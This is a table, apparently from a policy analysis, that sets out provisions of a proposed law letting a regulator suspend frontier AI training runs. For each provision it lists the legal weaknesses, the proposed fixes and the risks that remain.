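| The regulator may suspend a run, with no stated test | Courts may find the power too broad or arbitrary | The regulator must find in writing that the run poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or similar damage, and that milder measures would not be enough | The evidence about an unfinished model may be weak |
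| A suspension lasts up to 90 days | The government cannot explain why it needs so long | The first order lasts 14 days; extensions of up to 30 days each need new findings, with a limit of 90 days in total | The danger may last longer than 90 days |
| The developer has no right to a prompt hearing | Breach of due process | An officer independent of the regulator holds a first hearing within five days; courts may review the order at any time | A judge may lift an order before the regulator has gathered its evidence |
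| "Frontier AI" has no precise limit | The law covers the wrong models or soon goes out of date | Cover runs above 10²⁶ operations; the regulator may move the line between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ after public comment | A dangerous model may need less computation |
| A developer that disobeys pays a fine | The fine may be too small to deter or too large to justify | Set a daily fine with a maximum linked to revenue, starting when the developer receives the order | A rich developer may still decide to pay |
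| The whole law starts at once | The regulator has no procedures or staff | The suspension power starts at once; incident reports start after 60 days; the law provides money for staff | Hiring experts may take longer than 60 days |
| The regulator fills the gaps with its own rules | Emergency rules become permanent without comment | Interim rules expire after nine months, with one three-month extension, unless final rules replace them | Officials may run out of time and leave a gap |
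| The law has no end date | Emergency powers outlast the emergency | The law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it; an independent reviewer reports six months earlier | Legislators may renew it without reading the report, or let it lapse by accident |
| Nothing says what happens if a court strikes down one part | A safeguard may fall while the power survives | The rest of the law survives, except that the suspension power ends if a court strikes down the hearing, the time limits or the required findings | One successful lawsuit could remove the main power during a crisis |
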